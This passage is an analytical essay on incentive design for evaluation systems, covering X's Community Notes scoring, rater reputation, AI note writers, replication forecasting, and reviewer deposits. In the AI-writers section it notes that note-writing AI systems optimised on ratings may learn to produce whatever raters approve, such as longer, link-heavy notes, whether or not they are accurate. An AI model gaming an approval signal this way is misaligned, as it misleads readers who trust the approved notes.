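| DeSci Nodes design | Reviewers who put down a deposit | The other reviewers' verdicts | When all verdicts are in |

### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers on X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone if enough raters "from different points of view" find it helpful.

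To identify those points of view, an algorithm places all raters and notes on a single scale, using only the pattern of ratings. The scale turns out to match left and right in politics fairly well. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the model behind it:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)

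The note's score determines whether X shows it. In the version from late 2022, a note needed at least 0.4.

Suppose the overall average is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous. Eighty of them have position 1 and twenty have position −1. All eighty like the first note and all twenty dislike it, while three quarters of each side like the second note. The first note has more support, 80% against 75%. But the algorithm explains that support by the note's position, which leaves it with a score of only 0.2. The second note scores 0.45, so X shows it. (The real algorithm also pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings, and a note needs about ten to qualify.)

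People can vote for their own political side without checking any facts. The algorithm removes the effect of politics from the note's score, but not the effect of other signals that both sides respond to, such as a confident tone.

### How raters gain standing

In September 2022, Twitter (now X) introduced a score called Rating Impact. New contributors start at zero and can write notes once they reach five. According to the rules Social Media Today quotes, a contributor's score rises when they rate a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. The score falls when the rating contradicts that status.

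A separate score determines whose ratings count in the second round of scoring notes. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024 or earlier, gives the formula as

(matching early ratings − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) ÷ all early ratings

A rating is early if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status. Ratings of notes that never get a status don't count. Raters need a score of at least 0.66, so someone with ten early ratings must match the final status at least seven times. If one of that person's ten ratings called a highly abusive note helpful, seven matches would give a score of −0.3.

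Counting only early ratings prevents people from copying a result they can already see, but they can still guess it. Suppose a rater thinks a note is wrong but expects it to end up as "Helpful" with probability 0.8. An honest rating has a 20% chance of matching the result, and a dishonest one has an 80% chance. The rater can also skip the note and rate an easier one.

Late ratings affect a note's status but not the rater's score, which helps saboteurs. Columbia Journalism Review found Telegram users trying to push notes that X was already showing back to "Needs More Ratings", where readers would no longer see them. Under the formula, those votes would not lower the users' scores.

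### Did raters start to conform?

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that Rating Impact made people vote with the majority. Among 1,202 contributors active both before and after October 2022, the correlation between their ratings and the ratings predicted from their political positions fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of all raters on the minority side of the scale also fell, from 41.6% to 36.2%.

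These changes could mean that raters began to guess the consensus, or that they became less partisan and started judging notes on their merits. At about the same time, Twitter also made notes visible to more people and relaxed the standard for calling a note helpful.

The evidence that people avoided difficult notes is a little more specific. After the change, the share of ratings that contributors on the minority side gave to notes on controversial topics fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other contributors. Posts on controversial topics also benefited less from the relaxed standard. The share whose first note ended up as "Helpful" rose from 6% to 13%, compared with 6% to 20% for other posts. Alimohammadi and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive because they can't identify the cause.

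### Weighting raters without rewarding agreement

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model can predict well, even if they usually disagree with the majority. A rater's weight is 1 divided by the variance of the differences between their actual and predicted ratings. This weighting reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%.

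A rater can be predictable without being informative. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that a partisan who always votes the same way scores as reliable under any method that rewards consistency. They instead estimate how strongly each person's ratings rise and fall with the quality of the note, after removing the effect of politics. A rater whose adjusted ratings are unrelated to a note's estimated quality has no influence on that estimate.

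Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On widely seen notes, their method matched the existing method's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Accuracy here means closeness to the estimate that a very large number of ratings would give, because there is no ground truth. So if raters on both political sides miss the same mistake, the one rater who notices it will look insensitive to quality.

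Organised groups are a bigger danger. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted and barely affect other notes. The algorithm treats new raters as politically neutral until their ratings indicate otherwise, and Goyal and colleagues note that neutral raters have the most influence on a note's score. X limits new accounts by requiring contributors to have been active for six months and to verify a phone number, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026).

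### Notes written by machines

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, though people still do all the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X admits these writers and limits their output. A new AI writer first submits 50 notes that no rater sees. Software checks that the links work, that the notes are not abusive, and that people would probably find them helpful.

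After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated "Helpful" minus the number rated "Not Helpful", divided by the total. The total excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This tenfold increase gives the operator a strong reason to predict which notes people will approve of and hold back the rest.

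X's own AI writer does this with several models trained on past ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned "Helpful" status, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. By September 2026, the daily number of helpful notes from all writers was 86% higher than a year earlier.

The system saves raters' time partly by deleting notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This gives the first few raters a lot of power. It may also deny them credit, because under the formula above, a rater who spots a bad note earns nothing if the writer deletes it before it has a status.

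Studies of whether AI writes better notes than people seem to disagree. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months, and X showed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts.

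The choice of posts probably explains much of this. AI writers work on posts that many users have already asked someone to check. On the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose, human notes did about twice as well as human notes in general. The humans also had an advantage, since they usually wrote first and their notes collected more ratings.

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. Their advantage was largest among politically moderate raters.

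Notes that people and AI write together have done less well so far. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of collaborative notes became "Helpful". Half of them had five or fewer raters, so many had little chance of reaching that status.

All these figures measure approval. Miller, Baxter and colleagues cite a study that checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, but it was published before X allowed AI writers. A writer trained on ratings will learn to produce whatever raters like. In R Street's data, AI notes were about 50% longer than human ones and had more links. They may contain better evidence, or they may benefit from the same effect that made padded reviews score higher at NeurIPS. An organiser could find out by having experts check a random sample of the notes that raters approved.

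### Checking some forecasts against replications

Replication Markets used an outside check of this kind. It asked people to forecast whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. It paid traders in its markets according to the results of actual replications. It scored survey responses with surrogate scoring rules, which score people against each other's forecasts after correcting for estimated errors.

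Replications are expensive, so an organiser can afford only a few. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when only some forecasts are scored. If the organiser repeats one study in ten, chosen at random, multiplying the payments by ten keeps the incentive as strong as if every study were repeated. But someone who makes 100 forecasts gets only about ten scores, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck.

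The surveys, by contrast, give each person a score for every forecast almost immediately, but a mistake that most people share will distort those scores. An organiser with both kinds of score can use one to test the other. If the people with the best survey scores also do better on the replicated studies, the organiser has some reason to trust survey scores for the other studies. Taking the lower of a person's two scores, as in Prost's design, would penalise anyone who was right when their peers were wrong.

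If replications are delayed, an organiser may be tempted to pay traders according to the market's final price. Traders then have a reason to predict that price rather than whether a study will replicate. Suppose a share pays $1 if a study replicates and currently costs $0.50. A trader thinks the study has a 20% chance of replicating, but expects enthusiastic colleagues to push the final price to $0.60. If a replication will settle the market, the trader should sell, for an expected gain of $0.30 per share. If the final price will settle it, the trader should buy, for an expected gain of $0.10 per share.

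Self-resolving markets are meant to avoid this problem, but Srinivasan and colleagues' design relies on a random ending and a flat fee for the last few forecasters. An ordinary market with a fixed closing time has neither, so the last trader can profit by moving the price that determines everyone's payment. If the organiser switches to paying by final prices after trading has ended, the switch can't change earlier trades, but it can still pay the wrong people, and traders in the organiser's next market will take into account that it could happen again.

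### Asking where a paper should and will appear

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research papers publicly, but doesn't publish the papers itself. It asks each evaluator to judge what level of journal a paper deserves and to predict what level it will appear in.

Separating these questions helps someone like Ann, who has found a mistake that others will probably miss. She can say that the paper deserves a low-ranked journal and still predict that a prestigious one will accept it, so she doesn't have to hide the mistake to forecast accurately.

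Only the second answer can be checked against an outcome, though, and that outcome is mostly the opinion of another set of reviewers. A good record shows that an evaluator understands what journals accept. The evaluation may also make the forecast wrong. If an editor rejects the paper because of Ann's public report, her prediction that a prestigious journal would publish it will be wrong.

Scoring the forecasts too early would also favour optimists, because a paper that a good journal accepts quickly has an outcome to score, while one that five journals have rejected may still have none. The organiser could fix this by setting a deadline and counting "not published within four years" as an outcome. After five years, an evaluator who assesses two papers a year would then have only two forecasts ready to score.

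### Deposits that dissenters can lose

Roessler and Koellinger designed a review system for DeSci Nodes, a platform for publishing research. Reviewers bid for work by naming a fee and putting down a deposit in tokens. The system shortlists the bidders with the highest deposits and selects those asking the lowest fees. Reviewers who oppose a large majority lose their deposits.

The deposit gives reviewers something to lose if they answer at random, which a flat fee doesn't. But it can also penalize a reviewer who correctly disagrees with the others. Suppose Ann is one of five reviewers, each with a $50 fee and a $200 deposit, and a reviewer who disagrees with all four others loses the deposit. Ann reports a mistake that each of the others has an 80% chance of missing. If their chances are independent, all four miss it 41% of the time, and Ann loses her deposit.

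| Ann's verdict | Chance of losing the deposit | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the mistake | 41% | −$32 |
| Calls the paper sound | 0.2% | $50 |

Ann does better by reporting the mistake only if each of the others is more likely than not to find it. A simple bonus for agreement has the same threshold, but here she can end up worse off by reporting honestly than by not reviewing the paper at all.

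The bidding may remove her before she gets that far. If one paper in twenty contains such a mistake, honest reviewing costs her about $4 per paper in lost deposits. A reviewer who calls every paper sound loses almost nothing, so they can put down a larger deposit and accept a lower fee. Both steps of the selection therefore favour that reviewer.

A later check would help. When one reviewer reports a specific mistake, the organiser could hold all the deposits and ask a trusted expert to check the report. If the expert confirms the mistake, Ann gets her deposit back, and perhaps a reward as well. The organiser should also check some unanimous verdicts at random, as in the spot checks described earlier.

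### Recommending people and sharing in their results

A stake can also improve endorsements of people if it depends on something better than a majority vote. *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (Beaman and Magruder, 2012) tested this in Kolkata. People who had done a paid task could recommend someone they knew to do it next. Some received a fixed fee for the recommendation, while others received more if the person they recommended performed well.

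When the fee depended on performance, people who had done well at the task recommended better performers, but people who had done badly did not. The performance fee also made people less likely to recommend relatives. So some people knew who was good at the task but had other reasons to recommend someone else when their fee didn't depend on performance.

An editor who needs new reviewers could ask existing reviewers to endorse candidates, and tie part of each endorser's reputation to how well those candidates review. Endorsers would then have something to lose by being careless, and newcomers could start reviewing before they have a record. The difference between good and bad performers in Kolkata suggests asking only reviewers who have already done well.

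The experiment used a task whose results could be measured, which is usually not possible in reviewing. If the editor judged newcomers by their agreement with other reviewers, people would have a reason to recommend conformists. The editor could instead send each newcomer a few manuscripts with known mistakes, mixed in with ordinary ones, and reward whoever recommended the newcomers who found the mistakes.
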